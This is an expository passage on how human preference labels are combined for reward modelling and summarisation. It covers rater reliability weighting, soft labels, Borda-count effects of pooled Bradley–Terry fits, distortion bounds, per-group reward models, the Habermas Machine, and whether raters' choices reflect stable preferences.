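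If a rater's η falls below 0.5, Crowd-BT reverses their choices. This is useful if the rater has misread the instructions and keeps clicking on the worse summary. But suppose most raters of the Harwick summaries want the closing date, while one consistently chooses the cost instead because they care about the council's budget. Crowd-BT could give that rater an η near zero and count each choice of the cost as a vote for the closing date.

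### Reliability weights in preference training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply Dawid–Skene to DPO. They estimate each rater's reliability and the most likely answer for each pair, which can be a tie. They then drop the ties and give somewhat more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

They tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chat answers by 227 raters. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 35.6% for DPO with equally weighted votes and 38.3% for their method. Without the reliability estimates, their method's win rate fell to 35.8%. Simply dropping the pairs that raters were least confident about gave 36.1%.

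The gain may not come from knowing who is reliable. Using the estimates raised the share of pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, so the method also removes many disputed pairs. A second dataset didn't identify the raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone whose label came first in the list as one rater, everyone whose label came second as another, and so on. The method still raised the win rate, from 28.8% to 31.8%. They found systematic differences between these positions, but a position doesn't reliably identify a person. Dropping the same number of pairs with the closest votes would test more directly whether knowing who is reliable matters.

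The lowest reliability estimates in the first dataset belonged mainly to raters who had judged very few pairs. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) handles a similar problem by blending each person's estimate with the group average, giving the individual estimate a weight of τ²/(τ² + *V*), where τ² is how much people really vary and *V* is the uncertainty of that estimate. If we apply this method to reliability, with a group average of 75% and a typical spread of 10 points, a rater who got 2 of 5 test questions right would get an estimate of about 68%, while one who got 40 of 100 right would get about 46%.

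Raj used the formula to adjust for differences in how people use a 0-to-100 rating scale, which cut prediction error by 8.6%. The adjustment didn't change the model's accuracy on comparisons. Those differences don't affect comparisons, because raising or stretching all of one person's scores doesn't change which of two answers scores higher.

### Keeping the split vote

Another option is to train on the votes as they are. If a share *q* of raters chose summary S1 over S2, the reward model can minimise

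$$L = -q \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - (1-q)\log \sigma(r_2 - r_1).$$

This is called a soft label. After a 2–1 vote for S1, *q* is 2/3 and the loss is lowest when the model gives S1 odds of 2 to 1. A majority label sets *q* to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, as it would after a unanimous vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) constructs soft labels this way and counts a tie as half a vote for each side.

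*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that soft labels are the correct target when people systematically disagree. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that soft labels have also improved predictions in several settings. If a randomly chosen rater labels each pair, the single labels have the same average effect on training as soft labels, though each one is noisier. OpenAI's policy of one label per pair therefore preserved some information about disagreement that a majority vote would have removed.

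A reward model may still fail to learn which comparisons are contentious. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that, even when trained on every rater's label, reward models gave two chat answers a similar gap in scores whether raters disagreed or agreed about them, possibly because the text of two answers gives few clues about whether people will disagree. When a vote on the Harwick summaries splits 2–1, a soft label also doesn't show whether the dissenting rater misread the article or wanted to know something else.

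## Combining the labels of raters who value different things

When raters disagree because they want to know different things, collecting more votes or giving accurate raters more weight will not resolve the disagreement. Any rule for combining their choices has to favour some readers' priorities over others'. The usual method, which pools everyone's comparisons and fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores, also does this, though it is easy to miss.

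### A majority favourite that comes second

Suppose three summaries of the Harwick article are equally long and differ in one fact. Summary A gives the cost of the repairs, B the closing date and C the bus detour. Council spending matters most to 55% of readers, who rank the summaries A, B, C. The other 45% use the bridge and rank them B, C, A. Readers always choose according to their ranking.

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals. Now let randomly chosen readers compare each pair equally often, and fit one Bradley–Terry model to all their choices:

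| Summary | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cost) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |
| B (closing date) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 1.70 |
| C (detour) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | 0.37 |

B comes first. The scores imply that B would beat A in 63% of comparisons, although only 45% of readers prefer it.

This follows from how the fit works. If *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of readers who prefer *i* to *j*, the best-fitting log scores satisfy

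$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Each summary's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. When raters compare every pair of summaries equally often, a summary with more wins must have a higher score, so the model ranks the summaries by average win rate. The Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, produces the same order. B gets the most points because everyone prefers it to C.

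The result therefore depends on which pairs the raters saw. If nobody compares B with C, the model puts A first, with odds of 55 to 45 over each of the others. If the other two pairs are compared equally often, B overtakes A once comparisons of B with C make up more than about 6% of the total. Removing C would also put A first. The pool contains whatever the summariser happened to write, so the order of two good summaries can depend on a third that nobody would choose.

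B isn't obviously the wrong winner, though. Suppose the first group values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the second values A at 0 and B at 1. Readers then get 0.55 from A on average and 0.945 from B. But if the first group values B at only 0.1 and the second values A at 0.8, the averages are 0.91 for A and 0.505 for B. Each group ranks the summaries the same way in both cases, so we can't learn from these choices, however many we collect, which summary would do readers more good.

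### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the link to the Borda count holds in general. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what they want the text for and which instructions they were following.

Under their theorem, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks texts by Borda count, whatever the hidden context is. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any text any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. For instance, OpenAI's 2020 pairs included the reference summary far too often to have been drawn uniformly, and a neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores.

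A hypothetical chatbot for American students applying to college shows how combining raters' labels can harm a minority. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on all the raters' pooled labels teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money.

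Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling labels ranks texts by their average value to raters if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every text. But when people always choose what they value more, as in the Harwick example, no method that outputs a definite set of scores can recover that ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. The readers who want the cost could pretend to prefer the detour to the closing date. If about two thirds of them (36% of all readers) did so, A would come first. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but a product's users might if they knew how their votes would be used.

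As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each text. In one version, text *i* gets a mean μ<sub>*i*</sub> and a spread *s<sub>i</sub>*, and training minimises

$$L = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{chosen}} - \mu_{\text{rejected}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{chosen}}^2 + s_{\text{rejected}}^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A text that some raters love and others hate should get a wide spread.

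They tested this on real comparisons of chat answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the model wasn't given the criterion used for each pair. The texts explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the hidden difference in criteria.

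It also helped against prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. Another version of the new model, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, did so for 13%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% instead of 68%. With summaries, this cautious scoring would favour ones that no sizeable group dislikes. However, a wide spread shows only that raters differ, so a summariser would still need information about what each reader wants.

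### A Borda count of medical summarisers

Some researchers use the Borda count deliberately. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) had five raters compare the output of six programs that summarise the evidence on a medical question. In each of 452 comparisons, the rater chose the summary that more accurately reflected a human-written one, or neither.

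The team ranked the programs by number of wins for each rater separately, then gave a program five points for every rater who put it first, four for every rater who put it second, and so on. This gives all five raters equal weight, whereas a pooled fit would have given about half as much influence to the one rater who did half as many comparisons as the others.

The combined ranking put the program SciSpace last, although four of the seven automatic metrics had ranked it first. Wang and colleagues tested how stable the ranking was by resampling each rater's choices 10,000 times and recalculating the ranking each time. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original, so the broad order is fairly reliable but neighbouring places could easily swap. Part of this instability may come from counting wins instead of win rates, since a program that appeared in more of a rater's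 pairs had more chances to win.

They chose the Borda count as the method most likely to pick a program that would beat each of the others head to head. It can still miss such a program, as the Harwick example shows. Their raters also judged against a human-written summary, so they probably disagreed mostly about accuracy rather than about what matters.

### A compromise that neither rater likes

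In the Harwick example, pooling at least chose a summary that nobody ranked last. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, show that pooling can do worse. They simulated two people comparing coffees at different temperatures, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes.

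The same thing happened with text. One simulated rater preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens and another preferred sentences of 30 to 50. A language model trained on 32,768 of their pooled comparisons wrote far more medium-length sentences than a model trained on either rater's comparisons alone. When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, training correctly produced a mixture of short and long. The excess of medium-length sentences therefore came from treating two raters as one.

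Real raters are unlikely to be so neatly opposed, but pooling their labels is still a risk for summaries. If half the readers want a one-line alert about the bridge and half want a full paragraph, a pooled reward could favour a two-sentence summary, which would be too long for the first group and too short on detail for the second. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the coffee drinkers' tastes without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

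### How much pooling can cost the average reader

These examples show that pooling can go wrong but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out limits on the loss. They assume that each person *k* values every text *x* at some *u<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(k \text{ picks } x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_k(x) - u_k(y))\big).$$

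Here β measures how reliably people choose what they value more (it isn't the weight of the KL penalty). At β = 4.6, someone who values one text at 1 and another at 0 picks the second 1% of the time. The analysis also assumes unlimited comparisons, each made by a person drawn at random from the population, and considers one source text at a time.

Unlike the readers in the first example, these people reveal something about how strong their preferences are, because they choose more consistently when they care more. But strong preferences still count for too little. Suppose 19% of Harwick readers depend on the 41 bus, and value a summary that mentions the detour at 1 and one that mentions the cost at 0. The other 81% value the cost summary at 0.1 and the detour summary at 0. The bus users care ten times as much, but they choose the detour summary 99% of the time while the others choose the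 cost summary 61% of the time. Those rates are 49 and 11 points above an even split, so each bus user's preference counts only about four times as much. Overall the two summaries tie, even though the detour summary's average value across all readers is 2.3 times as high (0.19 against 0.081).

The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method actually achieves, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

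$$D = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many texts to choose from. At β = 4.6, *D* is 2.34, so the average reader might get only 43% of the achievable value.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It looks for a model whose texts would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with texts from any other model that meets the same limit on KL divergence. It does this without giving texts scores. In the first Harwick example, with no KL limit, it would choose A, the majority's favourite.

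| Method | Distortion without a KL limit (β = 4.6) | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Pooled reward model, or DPO | more than 2.34, at most 5.50 | can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential case arises when raters mostly compare texts that the trained model can't write often. Suppose raters nearly always judge summary X and summary Y against a third summary, Z, and the KL limit keeps the model from writing Z often. The scores of X and Y then mainly reflect how often each beats Z. A tiny minority who love Y can give it slightly more wins against Z, and the model will write Y even if almost everyone else gets more from X. If the two texts in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

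These results are for the worst populations that Gölz and colleagues could construct, so they don't estimate how much real summarisers lose. The most realistic case, in which raters compare texts written by the starting model, remains open; they could show only that pooling is worse than Nash learning there too. A summariser can also do well on average while neglecting one group of raters. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines this problem.

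### A reward model for each group

An alternative to pooling all the labels is to group the raters and train a separate reward model for each group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They retrain each model on its own raters' comparisons, reassign the raters and repeat until the groups stop changing. Users of the method don't have to specify in advance what each group wants, but they must choose the number of groups and record who made each comparison.

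In one set of tests, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model trained on both groups' labels predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group had ten times as many raters, the model predicted 72% of that group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also used simulated raters. Their program generated 971 comparisons from 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. They report that separate reward models raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6.

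Gopinadh and colleagues' experiment can't support their conclusion that pooling lets the majority dominate. They label one group the majority and the other two minorities, but all three had 20 raters, so size can't explain why one did better. The result does show that one simple model can't fit three conflicting tastes. The researchers didn't train a language model on the new rewards, so we don't know whether its answers would have suited the groups better.

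Training a separate reward model for each group leaves less data for each model. Splitting OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons among three groups would leave about 21,600 for each, and a separate model for every rater would need far more answers than most people will give. APRIL can work with ten choices only because it starts from a general estimate of importance. A summariser must also identify which group a new reader belongs to, and that can change with the reader's purpose.

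### Helping the worst-off group

Even with separate rewards, a newspaper may want to publish one summary for everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the model that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\text{model}} \; \min_{g} \; \text{average of } r_g(x,y) \; - \; \beta \times \text{KL divergence}$$

where *r<sub>g</sub>* is group *g*'s reward and β is again the weight of the KL penalty. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise it.

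They motivate this with what they call an impossibility result. With one pooled reward, the loss to a group has a lower bound that rises as the group's tastes become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. The name makes the result sound a little more significant than it is, since no training method can produce a single summary that is ideal for two groups that want different things.

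The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat those of the starting model, with GPT-4 judging separately for each simulated group:

| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group first | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Pooled, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

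The new method apparently learned from equal groups, so it is fairer to compare it with the middle row than with the last row, over which its gain looks impressive. Compared with the middle row, the worse-served group gained 5.5, 0.8 and 3.0 points. With only 50 test prompts, differences of this size could easily be luck.

In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive reviews that were too long, while the new method produced short positive ones. This is a good result, but the two preferences were easy to satisfy together because a review can be both short and positive. A one-line summary of the bridge article, by contrast, may not have room for both the cost and the detour.

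The rule can also leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose 99% of readers value one summary at 1 and another at 0.3, and the remaining 1% value them at 0.2 and 0.35. The lowest value any reader gives is 0.2 for the first summary and 0.3 for the second, so the rule picks the second. That choice is worse by 0.7 for 99% of readers and better by 0.15 for the other 1%.

Pairwise comparisons don't show which group of raters is worst off. The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from differences between rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any predicted choice. A team could set each group's reward for the reference summary to zero, but if the reference already suits one group better, this hides that group's advantage. Choosing the zero point is a judgement about fairness, because raters' choices between summaries don't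 determine it.

*MPO* (2025) points out that balancing competing rewards can also make training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

### Keeping several acceptable answers

Readers may disagree less than their choices suggest, because someone who would be happy with either the closing date or the detour still has to pick one in a comparison. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) dropped this requirement and asked real people which answers they found acceptable.

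Twenty Malaysians judged chatbot answers to questions about local life, such as how to handle language rules at work. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and each person could accept any number of the three answers. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters, so picking one winner would discard at least one answer that most raters accepted.

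This may matter because different answers can both be correct. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent might accept 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The raters accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The raters' written reasons, which often described a sensible local or practical point of view, are better evidence that the discarded answers had merit. Chua and colleagues also acknowledge that 20 people can't represent the country.

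The clearest finding is that a single person accepted more than one answer to the same prompt in 70% of cases. If readers treat summaries the same way, three people who would have been content with either summary could still vote 2–1 for the closing date over the detour. Asking them which summaries are acceptable would reveal this, but would lose any mild preference among the acceptable ones.

When several summaries are acceptable, the summariser must still choose among them. It could pick one at random, show several or ask the reader, but Chua and colleagues diagnose the problem without proposing a training method. Their threshold has the same weakness as any majority vote, since it discards an answer that only one of the three raters accepts.

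### Writing a statement for a divided group

All these methods choose among texts whose writers didn't know what the raters think. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), writes a new text from the group's opinions. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

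The system has two parts, both built from DeepMind's Chinchilla language model. The first learned by imitation to turn a set of opinions into a statement for the whole group. The second is a personalised reward model, which predicts how each member would rank the candidate statements. The team improved both over successive rounds of collecting data from people.

The first part writes many candidate statements, and the second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. This avoids much of the hidden context problem, because each member has written down what they think and the system keeps the members' predicted rankings separate until the vote.

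The voting rule is designed so that adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't change the outcome. This matters when a language model writes the candidates, since many will be almost the same. The Borda count lacks this property. The first Harwick example shows this if we treat C as a slightly worse copy of B. With only A and B, A wins by 55 to 45. Adding C gives B an extra win from every reader, which moves B into first place.

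### Testing the Habermas Machine

More than 5,700 adults in the UK took part in the experiments. In a typical session, a group of five discussed three questions in about an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never had to debate one another. For each question, the members

- privately wrote a short opinion
- ranked several group statements by how much they agreed with them
- wrote criticisms of the winning statement
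- ranked revised statements based on those criticisms
- chose between the original winner and the best revision.

In three sets of groups with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so because it came later or because they had put work into it. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 245 people, in which some new statements took the criticisms into account and others ignored them. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used their criticisms, even after a correction for length.

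The team also compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member wrote a statement for the others and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

The machine's advantage was modest, and the mediators were a fairly weak baseline. They had some training but weren't professionals, and they had no chance to revise their statements after hearing criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. Members still agreed more with the machine's statements after a correction for length.

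A statement can win agreement without being a good summary, for example by leaving out a point that matters greatly to one member and annoys the other four. In the study, 155 outsiders compared the statements with the opinions behind them. They rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. According to the summary at the front of the paper, outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for "perceived fairness", which is hard to reconcile with this result.

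The voting rule can't do much for a minority either, since it tends to favour whatever most members rank highest. Minority views have to be included when the statement is written, and members can ask for this in the round of criticism. Tessler and colleagues found signs in the text that the revisions incorporated minority criticisms. Groups were also less divided after using the machine, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. But support for the majority position grew, so some of this agreement came from people moving towards the larger side.

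The team repeated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population. Critics have mostly questioned the machine's purpose. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic discussion. That worry is fair, since people in this process write to a machine instead of talking to each other. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that little empirical work has tested language models in this role.

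The method's main advantage for summarising is that people state their opinions before it predicts their choices. But each member spends about five minutes per question writing an opinion, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants one fact from a summary, such as when the bridge will close.

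## Whether a rater's choice reports a stable judgement

People using the Habermas Machine write down an opinion before voting, so they have to form one first. A rater who compares two summaries about a bridge in a town they have never visited may have no view on whether the cost matters more than the bus detour, but still has to pick a summary. Every method so far has treated that choice as a report, perhaps noisy, of something the rater thinks.

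Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rater's choice often doesn't report a stable judgement. Training on human choices assumes that people have preferences about the texts, that the task records them, and that combining the answers recovers what people want. Researchers have argued at length about the third assumption but, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, have given the first two much less attention.

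### Four things a click can mean

The paper sorts raters' answers into four kinds. The table applies them to a rater who compares two equally long summaries and picks the one that mentions the repair cost over the one that mentions the detour.

| Kind of answer | How it might arise | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine preference | The rater follows the council's budget closely | Same choice next month, however the summaries are worded | Train on it |
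| Constructed preference | "£3 million" catches the rater's eye, though on another day the bus might have | Choice changes with the wording or context | Ask more carefully, interpret with caution |
| Non-attitude | The rater doesn't care about either fact and clicks at random | Repeats the choice about half the time | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Measurement artifact | The rater thinks the task is to spot spelling mistakes | Choice makes no sense given the task | Fix the instructions or screen the raters |

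All four raters produce the same label. A preference formed during the comparison can still be informative, since someone who would pick the summary that mentions the cost on three days out of four has a weak but real leaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such leanings can be reasonable, but they worry that a model will also learn whatever swayed the choice, such as the wording or order of the options.

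### Evidence from surveys and psychology

Much of the case that a rater's choice may not report a stable judgement comes from older research on people's opinions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people asked the same question months apart gave nearly random answers. Later work found that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the results. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people may choose A over B but then give B the higher score. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of 10% mortality.

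None of this evidence is about summaries. A rater with the article and both summaries on the screen has more to go on than someone answering a survey question about an unfamiliar policy. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that people probably have stable preferences when one text is clearly better. We should therefore expect raters to choose consistently against a summary with a made-up closing date, but to be much less consistent about whether the cost matters more than the detour. Unfortunately, we could learn the most about importance from the second kind of comparison.

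The paper's own data are less persuasive. The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers, where one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

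Because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among all answers. They also classified the cases themselves, and counted all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't see what preference anyone could have about a greeting. That is plausible, but it makes the result depend heavily on how much small talk was in the sample.

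They find that leaving out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in a second dataset, PluriHarms. But this analysis defines inconsistency differently, by comparing how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Prompts on one theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who notices the differences could count as inconsistent.

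In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) used a technique from psychology on 50 online raters who were comparing chatbot answers. After each choice, a page showed the rater the chosen answer and asked them to justify choosing it. Four times per person, it secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Raters missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

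This doesn't show that the raters had no real preference when they first chose. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, and they may have trusted what the page showed them. Some gave reasons that fitted their first choice without noticing anything wrong. The experiment is better evidence against relying on raters' explanations than against relying on their choices.

### Asking again

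Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking raters by repeating some questions, rewording others and swapping the order of the options. They also suggest comparing answers to different questions that involve the same value, and letting raters say they are unsure. The cheapest version repeats 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

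The recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater seems too low for judging individuals. Someone who tosses a coin every time will match 14 or more of 20 earlier choices about 6% of the time, and real raters match about 14. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days. They repeated 74% of choices when they had first called one chat answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

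The 68% is also hard to interpret. Suppose that some choices rest on a firm view and always come out the same, while the rest are coin tosses. If *s* is the share of firm choices, the repeat rate is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.68,$$

so *s* is 0.36, and nearly two thirds of the labels contain no information about what the rater wants. But suppose instead that every rater leans towards one answer in every pair and follows that leaning 80% of the time. The repeat rate is then

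$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68,$$

and every label is informative. A third session wouldn't help, because both accounts predict three matching answers 52% of the time. With four sessions, the coin-toss account predicts a 2–2 split in 24% of cases and the leaning account in 15%. Telling them apart would therefore take a lot of repeats, and one retest of ten people can't do it.

### Changing the screen

*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) is the only direct test here with summaries, and it is small. Six trained raters at Google, each with at least six months' experience judging summaries, used an old screen and a new one. On the old screen, they picked the best of five summaries. The new screen had more readable text and let raters click on a word to highlight it wherever it appeared in the article and the summaries. The task also changed,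 with raters ranking as many of the top summaries as they liked. They judged summaries of 500 articles with each screen, with three raters per article.

Average agreement on the best summary, corrected for chance, fell from 0.59 with the old screen to 0.46 with the new one. If raters chose all five summaries about equally often, two raters picked the same one about 67% of the time with the old screen and 57% with the new one.

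Unfamiliarity probably caused some of the drop, because agreement had risen to 0.52 by the last 100 judgements. The ranking task was also harder. Gooding and colleagues changed the screen and the task together, so they can't say which mattered more. The study shows that experienced raters' agreement depends partly on the set-up they are used to. It can't show that individual raters' judgements were unstable, because it reports only how far raters agreed with one another, not whether any of them changed their choice between the same summaries.

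The new screen also recorded how often raters changed their top choice before submitting, and this frequency was related to how well they agreed. Counting these changes could be an easy way to find the comparisons on which raters are still making up their minds.

### Confident wording

A rater's choice can be stable but based on a mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, sometimes instructing them to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

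| Style | Texts with a factual error, according to crowd workers | Texts with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the confident texts, while the crowd workers found the fewest there. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so their percentages are rough, but the gap for confident texts is too large to dismiss. Texts that sounded more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because better texts sound more assertive.

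The models in this experiment are now very old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The preference for confidence is still a concern because reward models can also learn to favour a confident tone, as *Reward Bias Substitution* warns. That paper doesn't retest whether people still miss errors in confident prose.

A rater may prefer the summary "The bridge will reopen in mid-April" to "The bridge should reopen after about six weeks" because it sounds better informed, even though the article gives only the planned length of the closure. The rater might make the same choice every time, so repeating the comparison would not distinguish this from a genuine preference.

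### When the choice isn't the rater's

Some raters use a language model to do their work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that companies had fired several contractors for using AI in their work on improving OpenAI's models. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Another said that people do it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

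A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The article is about ChatGPT material rather than summaries, and a few interviews can't show how common any of this is.

Repeating questions would catch raters who choose at random, but it might miss those who paste both summaries into a chatbot or always pick the worst one. The same chatbot may well give the same verdict twice, and always picking the worst summary is perfectly consistent. Reviewers at these companies look for repetitive words, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The first two signs can appear in written feedback, but not in a bare choice between two summaries.

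### Why trained raters may deserve more trust

Models can predict many of raters' choices, which suggests that the choices aren't mostly arbitrary. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of clear choices by people whose answers it hadn't trained on, compared with about 59% for a language model that hadn't trained on any choices. OpenAI's 2020 reward model also did well on new comparisons of summaries. Raters agree more after training, feedback and discussion, which suggests that they have some judgement to improve.

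This is a good reply to the claim that choices are mostly noise, but it is weaker for close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its predictions only on choices where people had called one answer much better, because their slight preferences were so inconsistent.

Good predictions also don't guarantee good labels. When Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of a reward model's training comparisons, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The model can still learn the right order if the better answer wins most comparisons of a given kind. But swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly eliminated the reward signal. With summaries, those pairs would presumably include many of the close choices between two reasonable facts.

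### Learning the instructions

Training can also make raters' choices consistent without making them reflect what the raters find important. Suppose a company tells its raters always to prefer the summary that mentions money. After a week of practice and feedback, they would agree almost perfectly, make the same choices a month later and be easy for a reward model to predict, even if they didn't care about money.

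OpenAI's instructions were far more sensible, but the same reasoning applies. The raters may have agreed with the researchers because training helped them notice what they already found important, or because they had learned what the researchers found important. The difference doesn't matter if the goal is a summariser that meets the researchers' standard, but it does matter if the choices are used as evidence of what people in general find important.

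Hosking and colleagues offer some evidence that instructions shape judgements. One group of raters checked texts for a list of errors before giving overall scores, while another gave only overall scores. The first group's scores correlated more strongly with the listed errors, and the researchers infer that the list influenced what raters cared about. But the first group had also marked the errors. Someone who is strict about relevance will mark more texts as irrelevant and also score them lower, so the correlation could be higher even if the list had no influence.

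### A repeat-and-reword test

Repeating and rewording the summaries can reveal choices that are random or depend on a single phrase. It can't distinguish a rater's own judgement from a well-learned rule, because both should produce consistent choices. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for a valid measurement but not sufficient. Telling judgement from rule-following also requires varying the instructions.

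Before any training, raters would say which of two summaries they would rather receive, or that they have no preference. Both summaries would be accurate and equally long, but they would differ in one fact, such as the detour or the cost. The researchers would then randomly split the raters into two groups and train each on a different set of reasonable guidelines. One set would stress practical consequences, and the other would stress causes and public spending.

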